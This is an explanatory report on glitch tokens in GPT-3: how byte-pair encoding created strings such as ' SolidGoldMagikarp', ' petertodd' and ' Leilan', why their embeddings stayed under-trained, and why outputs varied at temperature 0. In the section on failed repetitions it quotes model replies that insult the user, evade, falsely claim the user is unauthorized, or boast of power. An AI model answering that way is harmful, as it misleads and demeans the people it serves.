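# Glitch tokens and the petertodd and Leilan characters in GPT-3

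## Tokens, embeddings and the GPT-3 models

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave abnormally. In the simplest case, the model fails to repeat the string when a user asks for it. The best-known cases come from GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, lists 374 strings that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had trouble repeating, including ' SolidGoldMagikarp', ' petertodd' and ' Leilan'. Over the following months, Watkins repeatedly prompted GPT-3 about ' petertodd' and ' Leilan'. Its completions (the text a model writes after a prompt) kept portraying ' petertodd' as an antagonist or destroyer and ' Leilan' as a goddess. People still disagree about why. Some attribute the characters to accidents of the vocabulary, while Watkins has looked to archetypes, the recurring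 figures of myth and story.

This report uses ' petertodd', in quotation marks and with its leading space, to mean the token. The token has the same letters as the name of Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, but the models' outputs are not claims about him.

Much of the argument depends on how a string gets into a vocabulary and how, if at all, training changes it afterwards.

### How a string becomes a token

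Before a language model like GPT-3 processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are strings of characters that the model reads and writes as single units rather than letter by letter. The tokenizer then looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model works only with these numbers.

The GPT tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation systems, whose fixed lists of 30,000 to 50,000 words left out names and compounds. The algorithm starts by treating every character as a symbol. It then counts all adjacent pairs of symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and repeats the count and merge. Its only setting is the number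 of merges.

An invented corpus of fifteen words contains "_zog" (a username) eight times, "_dog" five times and "_zip" twice, where each underscore stands for the space before the word.

| Step | Most frequent pairs | New token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | o+g (13), _+z (10), z+o (8) | og |
| 2 | _+z (10), z+og (8), _+d (5), d+og (5) | _z |
| 3 | _z+og (8), _+d (5), d+og (5) | _zog |

Suppose the merging stops there. The vocabulary holds the seven original characters and three merged tokens. The username is a single token, while the ordinary word "_dog" still takes three ("_", "d", "og"). Two more merges would give "_dog" its own token. Byte-pair encoding chooses merges by how often pairs occur, regardless of meaning.

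A leading space also changes how a word is tokenized. If "zog" starts a text without a space, the learned merges produce "z" and "og", two tokens with no special connection to "_zog". Likewise, ' petertodd' and 'petertodd' reach a model as different inputs, so careful discussions of these tokens include the leading space.

Merging two tokens into a larger one also leaves the smaller tokens in the vocabulary, even when they no longer occur on their own. Sennrich and colleagues give the example of "safeguar", which appeared in their training text only as part of "safeguard".

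For GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, OpenAI built a tokenizer that starts from the 256 possible bytes instead of characters, so it can encode any string (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). OpenAI also blocked merges across character categories, to keep "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?" from each taking up a place in the vocabulary. The exception is that one space may attach to the front of a word, so a token can be a space followed by an unbroken run of letters. A username typed as one word can therefore become a single token if it is frequent enough, but "Peter Todd" cannot, because it has a space in the middle.

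The 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and a marker for the end of a document make a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which include both words and fragments. According to OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to its tokenizer software, "antidisestablishmentarianism" splits into "ant", "idis", "establishment", "arian" and "ism". The merged tokens are numbered in the order they were merged, so a high number means that a string was among the last added. ' SolidGoldMagikarp' is number 43453, and ' Leilan' is number 50216, about forty places from the end.

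### One vocabulary, several bodies of text

The text used to count pairs when building a tokenizer need not be the text on which the model later trains. For GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reused GPT-2's tokenizer unchanged. GPT-2 had trained on WebText, about eight million documents that OpenAI gathered by following links from Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, net upvotes). GPT-3 trained on a much broader mix. A filtered version of Common Crawl, a general scrape of the web, made up 60% of it and an expanded WebText 22%, with books and Wikipedia making up the rest. Brown and colleagues suspected that the old tokenizer, developed for almost entirely English text, was why GPT-3 translated poorly into Romanian.

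GPT-J, a model that the open-source group EleutherAI released in 2021, uses the same 50,257 tokens, plus 143 dummy entries to round the total up to 50,400.

A model that borrows a tokenizer built from different text risks having under-trained tokens, which are in its vocabulary but rarely or never appeared in its training text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) tested for these by prompting models to repeat a given token and flagging any token whose probability stayed below 1%. GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same collection of text as its tokenizer, and 10 of its 993 most suspect tokens were flagged. OLMo 7B uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different text, and 178 of 993 were flagged. The higher number for OLMo is what one would expect, though the two models also differ in other ways.

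### From a token to the next one

The model uses each token's number to look up its embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token and is adjusted during training. The list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2, 1,600 in the largest and 12,288 in the full-size GPT-3. Each model learns its own embeddings, even if it shares a vocabulary with another model.

The model passes the embeddings of the prompt's tokens through many layers of computation and ends up with a final list of numbers, call it h. To choose the next token it needs a second table, the output embeddings, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies h entry by entry with each row and adds up the products. The result for a token is its logit, the score that the model then converts into a probability:

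p(token) = exp(logit / T) / sum of exp(logit / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, which controls randomness. In a hypothetical vocabulary of three tokens, the logits after "The cat sat on the" might be 2 for ' mat', 1 for ' sofa' and 0 for ' roof'.

| Temperature | ' mat' | ' sofa' | ' roof' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.7 | 77.1% | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| 0 | always | never | never |

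The formula is undefined at zero, so by convention temperature 0 means always taking the highest-scoring token. In principle, this makes completions exactly repeatable. With glitch tokens, however, Rumbelow and Watkins often got different completions from the same prompt at temperature 0, so a single completion doesn't show what the model would always produce. A likely reason is that the top logits were nearly equal, and tiny numerical differences between runs changed which token was chosen.

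If the example had a fourth token with a logit of −10, its probability at temperature 1 would be about four in a million. A model that gives a token such a low score will almost never write it, even when the prompt calls for it. Training produces scores like that for tokens that never occur in the training data.

### What training does to an embedding

During training, the model computes probabilities for the next token in a piece of real text, and an optimiser then adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make the true next token more likely. This is repeated a huge number of times. How far each adjustment moves an embedding depends on which of the two tables the embedding is in.

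On the input side, the nudge reaches only the tokens that were present. If ' zog' is not in the text, the prediction did not depend on its row, and the row gets no correction. One thing can still change it. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks the numbers slightly at every step to keep them small. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, an absent token's embedding e simply becomes

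e ← (1 − ηλ) · e

at each step. If ηλ were one in 100,000, then 100,000 steps would leave about 37% of the starting values and 500,000 steps less than 1%. Without weight decay the row keeps the small random values it started with. Neither outcome contains any information about the string.

Output rows behave differently, because every token in the vocabulary gets a logit at every prediction, present or not. The standard update for a token's output row is

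e ← e − η · (p − y) · h

where p is the probability the model gave the token, and y is 1 if it was the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, y is always 0, so each step pushes its row away from whatever h happened to be. The pushes are larger while the model still gives the token some probability and fade as p approaches zero. Land and Bartolo point out that all untrained tokens get much the same treatment, so their output rows end up pointing in a similar direction. That common direction is what lets the model give all of them very negative logits at once.

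Some models, including GPT-2 but not GPT-J, use a single table for both jobs, which is called tying the embeddings. In a tied model, training still moves the row of an absent string, possibly quite far, but only through the output side. The row therefore reflects that the string was never the right answer, and nothing about what it might refer to. Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 as having GPT-2's architecture apart from a change in another component, which would make its embeddings tied as well, though nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

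The public embeddings mostly fit this picture. In GPT-J, Rumbelow and Watkins measured ' SolidGoldMagikarp' at a distance of 0.06 from the centroid, the average of all the model's token embeddings. The average distance for all tokens was 1.00, so the token is about where a row that barely changed in training should be. The two GPT-2 models they examined, both with tied embeddings, gave opposite results. The odd tokens are close to the centroid in the smallest GPT-2 but among the farthest from it in the largest, at about 3.3 against an average of 1.84. Rumbelow and Watkins thought different starting values might explain the contrast but did not confirm this. The shared push on the output side could also move a cluster of tokens outwards.

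A token that never appears in training is the extreme case. If a token appears a few dozen times, its input embedding gets only a few dozen corrections, compared with millions for a common word. The embedding may carry a faint, partial trace of the contexts the token appeared in. Prompting alone can only suggest how much of a trace ' petertodd' and ' Leilan' carried in GPT-3.

### The models

A base model is trained only to continue text, so it processes a request like "Please repeat this string" as the opening of a document. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are base models, to repeat strings, the models almost never complied, so these failures were not evidence of a glitch. Rumbelow and Watkins switched to prompts with three examples of a string and its copy, followed by the string under test, which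 gave the models a pattern to continue.

Anyone can download GPT-2 or GPT-J and read the embeddings, but OpenAI offered the GPT-3 models only as a service. Researchers could send prompts and collect completions but could not inspect the models' internals. Statements about where ' petertodd' sits among GPT-3's embeddings are therefore inferences from smaller models with the same vocabulary.

The later GPT-3 models have 24 extra tokens for runs of spaces in computer code. OpenAI notes that the old and new vocabularies usually give the same tokens outside code, so the change hardly matters for ' petertodd' or ' Leilan'.

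ChatGPT is harder to describe because OpenAI kept replacing the model behind the name. In January 2023 it mishandled strings from the old vocabulary, which suggests that it still used that vocabulary or something close to it. Soon after the findings became public, Watkins reported in a comment that OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT overnight. By June 2023, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, the model behind ChatGPT used the same new tokenizer as GPT-4, with a vocabulary of about 100,000. That model may not receive ' petertodd' as a single token, so a later ChatGPT repeating the string correctly is not evidence about the earlier one.

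| Model | Type | Vocabulary | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Base | 50,257 | Yes |
| GPT-J (2021) | Base | 50,400 (the same 50,257 plus 143 dummies) | Yes |
| davinci | Base; the original full-size GPT-3 | 50,257 | No |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 50,257 | No |
| code-davinci-002 | Base, trained on text and code | 50,281 (the same 50,257 plus 24) | No |
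| text-davinci-003 | Instruction-tuned | 50,281 | No |
| ChatGPT, early 2023 | Instruction-tuned for conversation | Apparently the old vocabulary in January; about 100,000 by June | No |

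## January 2023: tokens that GPT-3 could not repeat

The discovery was a by-product of other work. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) wrote *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* mainly to present a method for generating prompts automatically, which they had developed over two months at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. The post went up on 5 February 2023, and a more technical one followed the next day.

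### Odd strings near the centroid

The method searches for the prompt that makes a model most likely to write a target token, such as ' girl', next. It improves the prompt by adjusting embeddings in many small steps. Tokens can't be adjusted this way because the vocabulary has nothing halfway between ' cat' and ' dog'. A constraint keeps the embeddings close to those of real tokens.

This works only if tokens with related meanings have embeddings near each other. Rumbelow and Watkins found that they do. They used k-means clustering, which assigns every token to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats. Many of the resulting groups made sense, and different random starts produced much the same groups.

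To see what each group was about, Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token closest to its centre, expecting a typical member. The same handful of strings kept coming up instead, including control characters and long strings such as ' TheNitromeFan', ' SolidGoldMagikarp' and 'cloneembedreportprint'. Most of the time, the token closest to a group's centre did not belong to that group. Many of these tokens had embeddings among the closest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary, not the closest to zero as Rumbelow and Watkins had first suspected.

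A token near the centroid can be the closest one to so many groups' centres because the groups' own members are typically farther away. In GPT-J, an average token is about 1.00 from the centroid. If a group's centre is 0.5 from the centroid, the average squared distance of the group's members from their own centre is about 1.00² − 0.5² = 0.75, so a typical member is about 0.87 away. A token almost on the centroid is only about 0.5 away, although it has nothing to do with the group. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, distances bunch around the typical value, so few members are much closer than 0.87. The general name for this effect is hubness, as a commenter pointed out to Rumbelow and Watkins.

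The fifty tokens closest to GPT-J's centroid are between 0.062 and 0.145 from it. ' SolidGoldMagikarp' is fifth, at 0.063. Neither ' petertodd' nor ' Leilan' is among the fifty, though their positions in GPT-3 may differ.

The pattern did not hold in every model. ' TheNitrome' appears in Rumbelow and Watkins's lists for all three models they measured:

| Model | Average distance from the centroid | Distance of ' TheNitrome' | Distance relative to the average |
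|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 3.39 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| GPT2-xl | 1.84 | 3.32 | 1.81 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, the tokens closest to the centroid are common ones such as ' It' and ' That'. In GPT2-small, ' TheNitrome' is among the closest tokens, but 'soDeliveryDate', 'inventoryQuantity' and 'natureconservancy', which Rumbelow and Watkins also counted as glitch tokens, are among the farthest, at distances of more than 5. Distance from the centroid led to the strings, but identifying glitch tokens reliably required prompting a model with each one.

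### From 50,257 tokens to 133

Web searches for the strings found little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them. It treated ' SolidGoldMagikarp' as the word "distribute". Over many attempts, it reliably repeated ' TheNitromeFan' as "182" and ' guiActiveUn' as "reception". With most of the strings, it stopped after the opening quotation mark. Watkins suggested in a comment that the model was producing the end-of-document marker in place of the string, which would end the reply there.

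ChatGPT was poorly suited to the experiments because it had no temperature setting and OpenAI kept changing it. When asked to repeat ' Smartstocks', it answered "Followers" at first and "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that it stalled. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore moved most of the work to davinci-instruct-beta at temperature 0. They used twelve wordings of a request to repeat a quoted string.

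They then searched the whole vocabulary:

1. They put each of the 50,257 tokens into a request of this kind and sent it to davinci-instruct-beta.
2. They compared each completion with the token by pattern matching, ignoring quotation marks and capitals. The model had repeated the vast majority, sometimes with hyphens between the letters. A few thousand suspects remained.
3. They grouped the suspects into lists of 50 and asked ChatGPT to repeat each list as accurately as possible. This left 374.
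4. They divided the 374 by judgement into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones.

The second group consists mostly of word fragments. ChatGPT repeated 'bsite' as "website" and 'ysics' as "physics". It could write these fragments inside a word but tended not to write them alone, as one would expect from a model that has almost never seen "ysics" without "ph" in front of it. This is a different problem from repeating "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

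The distinction between the groups was loose. ' petertodd' was on the weird list early on, while ' Leilan' was at first among the 241 confused tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins added it to the weird list later, as that list grew to 141. They did not claim that either list was complete, and the procedure could easily have missed tokens. Step 1 tested each token only once, so one lucky completion was enough to clear it. Step 3 used ChatGPT instead of GPT-3, so it dropped any token that ChatGPT could repeat, even if GPT-3 could not.

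The other tokens do provide one good control, though. The same kind of request to the same model worked for nearly all of them, so the request itself can't explain the failures.

Small changes to a prompt could determine whether the model repeated a string correctly. The model receives 'rawdownload' as the single token 30905 when it directly follows a quotation mark, but as ' raw' and 'download', two ordinary tokens that it can copy easily, when it follows a space. One commenter found that ChatGPT repeated a string correctly without quotation marks but failed with them, and Watkins attributed this to the same kind of difference in tokenization.

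### How the repetitions failed

Rumbelow and Watkins sorted the failures by type. These examples all come from davinci-instruct-beta:

| Type of failure | String in the request | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 'StreamerBot' | A reply along the lines of "I don't know what you're talking about" |
| Insult | 'StreamerBot' | "You're a jerk." |
| Unrelated word | ' DevOnline' | "dog" |
| Another glitch token | 'EStreamFrame' | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." |
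| Spelling out something else | 'oreAndOnline' | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
| False pronunciation | 'oreAndOnline' | "It's pronounced 'noun'," |

In other replies, GPT-3 refused with messages such as "You are not authorized to access this information." It answered ' petertodd' with a sentence about madness and unfairness, spelled out with hyphens, which drew particular attention to that token.

Some of the wrong answers contained correct information about the token. GPT-3 receives 'InstoreAndOnline' as a single number, not as letters, yet its replies included "Institute", "Instruction" and other strings beginning with "Inst". Asked to repeat 'TPPStreamerBot', it answered "TPP practition". The model must therefore have learned something about how these tokens are spelled. A commenter on the second post got a similar result for meaning by asking text-davinci-003 to list words associated with each glitch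 token. For ' gmaxwell', the username of a Bitcoin developer, the list began with "Cryptocurrency, Blockchain, Bitcoin". For ' SolidGoldMagikarp' it began with "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate", which are near-synonyms of ChatGPT's "distribute" and unrelated to the string.

The model had apparently learned more about some glitch tokens than others. It had picked up something correct about ' gmaxwell', it seems. Two models gave ' SolidGoldMagikarp' the same wrong meaning, which suggests that the token had a stable position in the embedding space and that the models were not making a new random guess each time. A consistent theme in the completions for ' petertodd' or ' Leilan' therefore does not by itself show that the model learned anything about the name.

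GPT-3 replaced one glitch token with another often enough that Rumbelow and Watkins drew a network of the cases among the first 80 or so tokens. The replacement was often a string that the model failed to produce when asked for it directly. For example, GPT-3 could produce ' Dragonbound' when asked for a Japanese string that means roughly "dragon caller", but it replied "Deity" to all twelve wordings of the request for ' Dragonbound' itself.

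One frequent substitute was ' newcom', the beginning of "newcomer", which GPT models repeat without difficulty and which is therefore not a glitch token. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that it appeared in about 15% of the many thousands of completions they generated from 133 tokens and twelve prompt wordings. GPT-2 and GPT-J did not show this pattern. They guessed that ' newcom' had a privileged position among GPT-3's embeddings, but they had no access to the embeddings to check.

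That 15% is the only overall frequency in the two posts. The insults and ominous jokes are selected examples, and the posts don't include counts of how often a typical glitch token produced one. GPT2-xl sometimes took an ominous tone too. When Rumbelow and Watkins gave it the same requests, most replies were bland apologies, but a few were grandiose claims such as "I am the one who is the most powerful in the world." They did not report what ordinary strings produced in the same model.

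A commenter gave GPT-3 a prompt that described the glitch tokens as a coded language "invented by something to articulate its internal state and objectives" and asked for a sentence in that language. GPT-3 wrote about a powerful being that distributes its code across the universe. When the commenter sent the same prompt without any tokens, GPT-3 wrote "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential". The first answer was more menacing, but the prompt produced a self-aware entity with a mission even without the tokens.

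### The repetition test on open models

For GPT-2 and GPT-J, Rumbelow and Watkins used prompts with three examples of copied strings: 'Turntable', ' expectation' and '215'. The examples varied in capitals, digits and leading spaces so that the model would not take any of these features as part of the pattern. Rumbelow and Watkins tested 85 glitch tokens and, for comparison, 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

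| Model | Glitch tokens repeated (of 85) | English words (of 100) | Nonsense strings (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 (21%) | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 (51%) | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 (20%) | 100 | 100 |

The nonsense strings are the more informative baseline because GPT-J copied every one, though it can hardly have seen those exact strings in training. An unfamiliar string is therefore not a problem in itself. The tokenizer splits random letters and digits into short pieces, each of which the model has seen many times. A glitch token is a single unit that the model has barely seen, so it has no familiar parts to copy.

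The test also shows that repeating these tokens was not impossible. Even GPT-J managed 17 of them, and GPT2-xl managed half.

GPT2-xl's better result is harder to explain, since GPT-J is the larger model and copied the ordinary strings perfectly. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that tokens closer to the centroid are harder to repeat, which fits GPT2-xl, the only one of the three models where the odd tokens are far from the centroid. A commenter pointed instead to GPT-J's separate input and output embedding tables, which should make a rarely seen token harder to write. That may partly explain GPT-J's result, but GPT2-small uses one table for both, as GPT2-xl does, and still repeated only 18. Comparing three models that differ in size, training text and design can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be whether tokens closer to the centroid fail more often within a single model.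 Rumbelow and Watkins planned to look into this correlation but gave no result in either post.

### Why the output varied at temperature 0

Rumbelow and Watkins first noticed the variation with 'StreamerBot'. One attempt produced the insult in the table, but repeating the same request often produced an evasive reply. For ' guiActiveUn' they got "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often.

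They guessed that rounding errors were deciding near-ties between logits, which would be common if the model "doesn't know what to do" with a glitch token. The two replies to ' guiActiveUn' are identical up to "You are", so only ' not' and ' a' need to have been nearly tied. After that, the replies could differ because the model was continuing different text.

Commenters on the first post added that the variation was not limited to glitch tokens. One reported that GPT-3's probabilities for the top tokens could change by about 1% between identical calls, even with ordinary prompts. The proposed explanation was that the logits themselves varied slightly from call to call, because the hardware used low-precision arithmetic and did not always add numbers in the same order.

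Later research supports this explanation and describes the mechanism. Computers store such numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of addition affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting first gives 0.1. In September 2025, Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab, examined why this makes language models unpredictable. He found that the result changes with the batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together, because the software splits up its sums differently for different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see, so the output seems to them to vary for no reason. The usual explanation had been that parallel processors finish in a random order, but He found that the same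 matrix multiplication on the same data gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

He also measured the effect by sending one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. He got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After he replaced the software routines with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

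The other half of Rumbelow and Watkins's guess concerns near-ties between possible next words. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on twelve combinations of graphics processor, processor count and batch size. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but in another run with the same text so far, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. With a common 16-bit number format, more than 90% of one model's answers to a set of maths problems differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format. If GPT-3 ran in 16 bits, as commenters assumed, it would have been prone to the same problem.

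*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) separated the size of the numerical error from the closeness of the tie. It ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the model's top choice at 32,640 points. The choice changed at 62 of them. All 62 were among the 1,405 points where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, so the leading token was at most about 5% likelier than the runner-up. When the text was run alone twice, no choices changed. The size of the error was roughly constant, and if anything slightly smaller where the model was uncertain. If the same holds for GPT-3, glitch tokens put the model in situations where ordinary errors were enough to change the answer, rather than causing larger errors.

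Such changes are usually rare. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that batching changed the chosen token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in five models. At 0.5%, a ten-token reply would differ about one time in twenty. An even split between "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." is far more variation than that, and is what would happen if the top candidate tokens were almost equally likely. The comparison is loose, since none of these experiments involved GPT-3 or glitch tokens, and Rumbelow and Watkins did not publish the logits behind their examples.

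The variation also limits what can be concluded from the early completions, because Rumbelow and Watkins rarely repeated a request more than 15 times. A reply that came up in 5% of runs would be missing from a set of 15 almost half the time, and a reply that came up once might be typical or rare.

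## February 2023: where the strings came from and why they were under-trained

The repetition tests did not explain how a string like ' SolidGoldMagikarp' got into the vocabulary. Rumbelow and Watkins collected answers in a third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), published on 14 February. They worked through a list of 140 glitch tokens, and readers filled many of the gaps in the comments. Most of the strings come from a few places where software or a person had produced the same text over and over.

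### Reddit users who counted

Six of the tokens are the names of Reddit users: ' SolidGoldMagikarp', ' TheNitromeFan', ' RandomRedditorWithNo', ' Smartstocks', ' Adinida' and ' davidjl', which is davidjl123 without the digits. All six took part in r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards together by posting one number per comment. According to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, davidjl123 leads the forum's league table, the "Hall of Counters", with 163,477 posts. Users' names appear both in this table and on each of their comments, and either could have repeated a name often enough for it to become a token.

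The order of the tokens gives some independent support. Token numbers follow the order of the merges, from the most frequent pair down, so tokens with neighbouring numbers had nearly equal counts when the algorithm created them. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024), by Lao Mein, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, applies this to the old vocabulary and notes that ' TheNitrome' is number 42089 and ' TheNitromeFan' is 42090. If ' TheNitrome' had often appeared without "Fan", the longer string would have had a clearly lower count, and other merges would have come in between. Almost every ' TheNitrome' in the tokenizer's text must therefore have been part of the username TheNitromeFan.

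'GoldMagikarp' and ' SolidGoldMagikarp' are much further apart, at 42202 and 43453. A simple explanation is the leading space. Reddit often writes a username as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", with no space before "Solid". Both forms of the name add to the count for 'GoldMagikarp', but only the form with a space adds to the count for ' SolidGoldMagikarp'. Lao Mein guessed that the algorithm processed more of the user's posts later on, but that can't be right, because byte-pair encoding counts the whole text at every step.

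Lao Mein also used neighbouring token numbers to guess at sources. 'natureconservancy' and 'assetsadobe' are a couple of places apart, and both probably come from the Nature Conservancy's website, where a page template would include each once per page. This is only a hint, since two unrelated strings can appear equally often.

### Shops, games and log files

Several glitch tokens are field names from online shops. Rumbelow and Watkins found 'quickShipAvailable', 'isSpecialOrderable', 'inventoryQuantity', 'catentry' and 'BuyableInstoreAndOnline' in the code of what looked like a product page for a dress. A shop's software writes the same field names into the code of every product page, so a large shop could repeat them thousands of times where customers don't see them.

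Another group of tokens came from computer games. Ten come from Kerbal Space Program, a game about building rockets, and three of those ('srfN', 'istg' and 'sqor') appear in a saved game that a player shared to demonstrate a docking bug. 'ForgeModLoader' and 'UCHIJ' appear in logs from Minecraft. 'cffffcc' is most of a colour code that turns text yellow in World of Warcraft.

Some of the attributions are guesses. Rumbelow and Watkins thought that 'EngineDebug' most likely came from a cheat for a paintball game, while Lao Mein found it in an error log from the game RimWorld. Rumbelow and Watkins traced the Japanese characters 'ーン' to a cartoon horse-girl. Lao Mein found the same characters at the end of the Japanese word for "blockchain", though GPT-2 tends to continue them with text from a mobile game. A web search can show where a string occurs today, but not which copy OpenAI collected.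 Neither Lao Mein nor Rumbelow and Watkins found a convincing source for '?????-?????-'.

### Two Bitcoin developers

The tokens ' petertodd' and ' gmaxwell' match the online names of two Bitcoin developers, Peter Todd and Greg Maxwell. Todd uses "petertodd" on GitHub and Reddit, and his website is petertodd.org. Rumbelow and Watkins considered other people called Peter Todd, including a Canadian academic administrator, but GPT-3's completions about the token often mentioned Bitcoin, blockchains and online disputes.

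The frequency of two developers' names is harder to explain. ' petertodd' is number 37444, well before ' SolidGoldMagikarp' and ' Leilan', so it was at least as frequent as either of them in the text used to build the tokenizer. In a comment on the first post, Maxwell wrote that he and Todd had been the targets of many abusive Reddit comments because of their work on Bitcoin. He guessed that OpenAI had counted those comments when it built the tokenizer, then noticed an early model repeating the abuse and removed text about the two men before training. Other commenters disputed this, and Rumbelow and Watkins concluded that "No one really knows."

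### Puzzle & Dragons

The last large group of strings puzzled Rumbelow and Watkins longest. It includes ' Leilan', ' Skydragon', ' Mechdragon', ' Dragonbound', 'TAMADRA' and Japanese strings meaning "dragon caller" and "Zeus". They all come from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game whose characters include gods, dragons and heroes from many traditions. The fragments 'aterasu' and 'uyomi' are the ends of the names Amaterasu and Tsukuyomi, the Japanese sun goddess and moon god, who also appear in the game.

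Even a small part of the game could produce tokens. Three nested tokens spell the Japanese for "thirty-one". A reader traced them to a promotion with the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, for which the game added a themed dungeon with seven characters whose names began with "thirty-one".

In the game, Leilan is a fire character, part dragon and part goddess. Rumbelow and Watkins thought she had no basis in traditional mythology, but a reader pointed out that she belongs to a group of goddesses modelled on the animals of the Chinese constellations, and that hers is the red bird. The reader also suggested why her name in particular became a glitch token. Names such as Haku, another goddess in the group, also appear in plenty of other text, which would give a model more to learn from.

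The best evidence for how these names entered the vocabulary came from the blogger nostalgebraist. According to *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023), nostalgebraist searched the roughly 20% of the text used to build the tokenizer that is public and found garbled dumps of text from Puzzle & Dragons, apparently log files. A log that repeatedly lists every monster in the game would produce this sort of vocabulary entry. The find shows that the game's text was present when OpenAI counted pairs to build the vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the text was missing from the data OpenAI used to train its models.

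### How a frequent string becomes an under-trained token

The usual explanation for glitch tokens starts with a string that is very common in the text used to build the tokenizer but comes almost entirely from one source, such as counting threads or game logs. Byte-pair encoding makes the string a single token, as it would a word that is common everywhere.

The model then trains on text from which most of that source is missing. The developer may drop pages of bare numbers, markup or logs because they are poor examples of writing, or may reuse the tokenizer on a different collection, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 mostly on Common Crawl. In both cases, how concentrated a string is in the missing source matters more than its total count. Removing r/counting would hardly change how often ' dog' occurs, but it could remove nearly every ' TheNitromeFan'.

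If a token almost never occurs in the training data, training barely corrects its input embedding but lowers its output score at nearly every step. To repeat a token, a model has to turn the token's input embedding into a final vector that gives the same token the highest score. Training teaches the model to do this for ordinary tokens whenever a text repeats a word. For a token that never occurs, the model doesn't learn to do this, and it also learns not to output the token. This is enough to explain most of the failures that Rumbelow and Watkins saw in January.

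Some tokens become rare even when the text doesn't change. ' practition' is number 17629 in the vocabulary, but the longer tokens ' practitioner' and ' practitioners' are used in nearly every place it would otherwise appear. Lao Mein found only 13 examples of ' practition' in a reconstruction of GPT-2's training text, mostly misspellings, stray line breaks and variants such as "practitioning". The same three tokens are in OpenAI's later vocabularies, so the pattern comes from the algorithm rather than from one particular collection of web pages. *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, a short LessWrong post, reported that some of these fragments start to behave abnormally below a frequency of about 15.

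### Searching a copy of the training text

In *Glitch Token Catalog* (2024), Lao Mein doubted that OpenAI had excluded most glitch tokens from the training text, and searched for them in OpenWebText. OpenAI never released the original WebText, but other researchers followed its recipe and published OpenWebText as their own version, according to EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*. Lao Mein tokenized its approximately eight million documents in 20,610 files of roughly 390 documents each.

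| Token | Number | Files | Occurrences | Main source in OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 64-character run of 'ÃÂ' | 35496 | 26 | 9,468 | Old comments on archive.org |
| '@#&' | 48193 | 25 | 3,331 | A script for a Minecraft add-on (3,299 of them) |
| 'UCHIJ' | 39253 | 5 | 880 | Minecraft crash logs |
| 'catentry' | 39165 | 4 | 456 | Shop inventory data |
| ' practition' | 17629 | 13 | 13 | Misspellings and broken words |
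| 'EStreamFrame' | 43177 | 0 | 0 | None |

The search confirmed that glitch tokens are rare. Most of the known ones were near the bottom of the frequency list, and most of the other tokens Lao Mein tested from the bottom also misbehaved. But most glitch tokens did appear in the text. If GPT-2's real training text was similar, the model was trained on the long run of 'ÃÂ' (the residue of a text-encoding error) thousands of times and still couldn't handle it. A few tokens that behaved oddly were common, such as '.[', which often occurs where a Wikipedia sentence ends in a reference mark and was in 20,604 of the 20,610 files.

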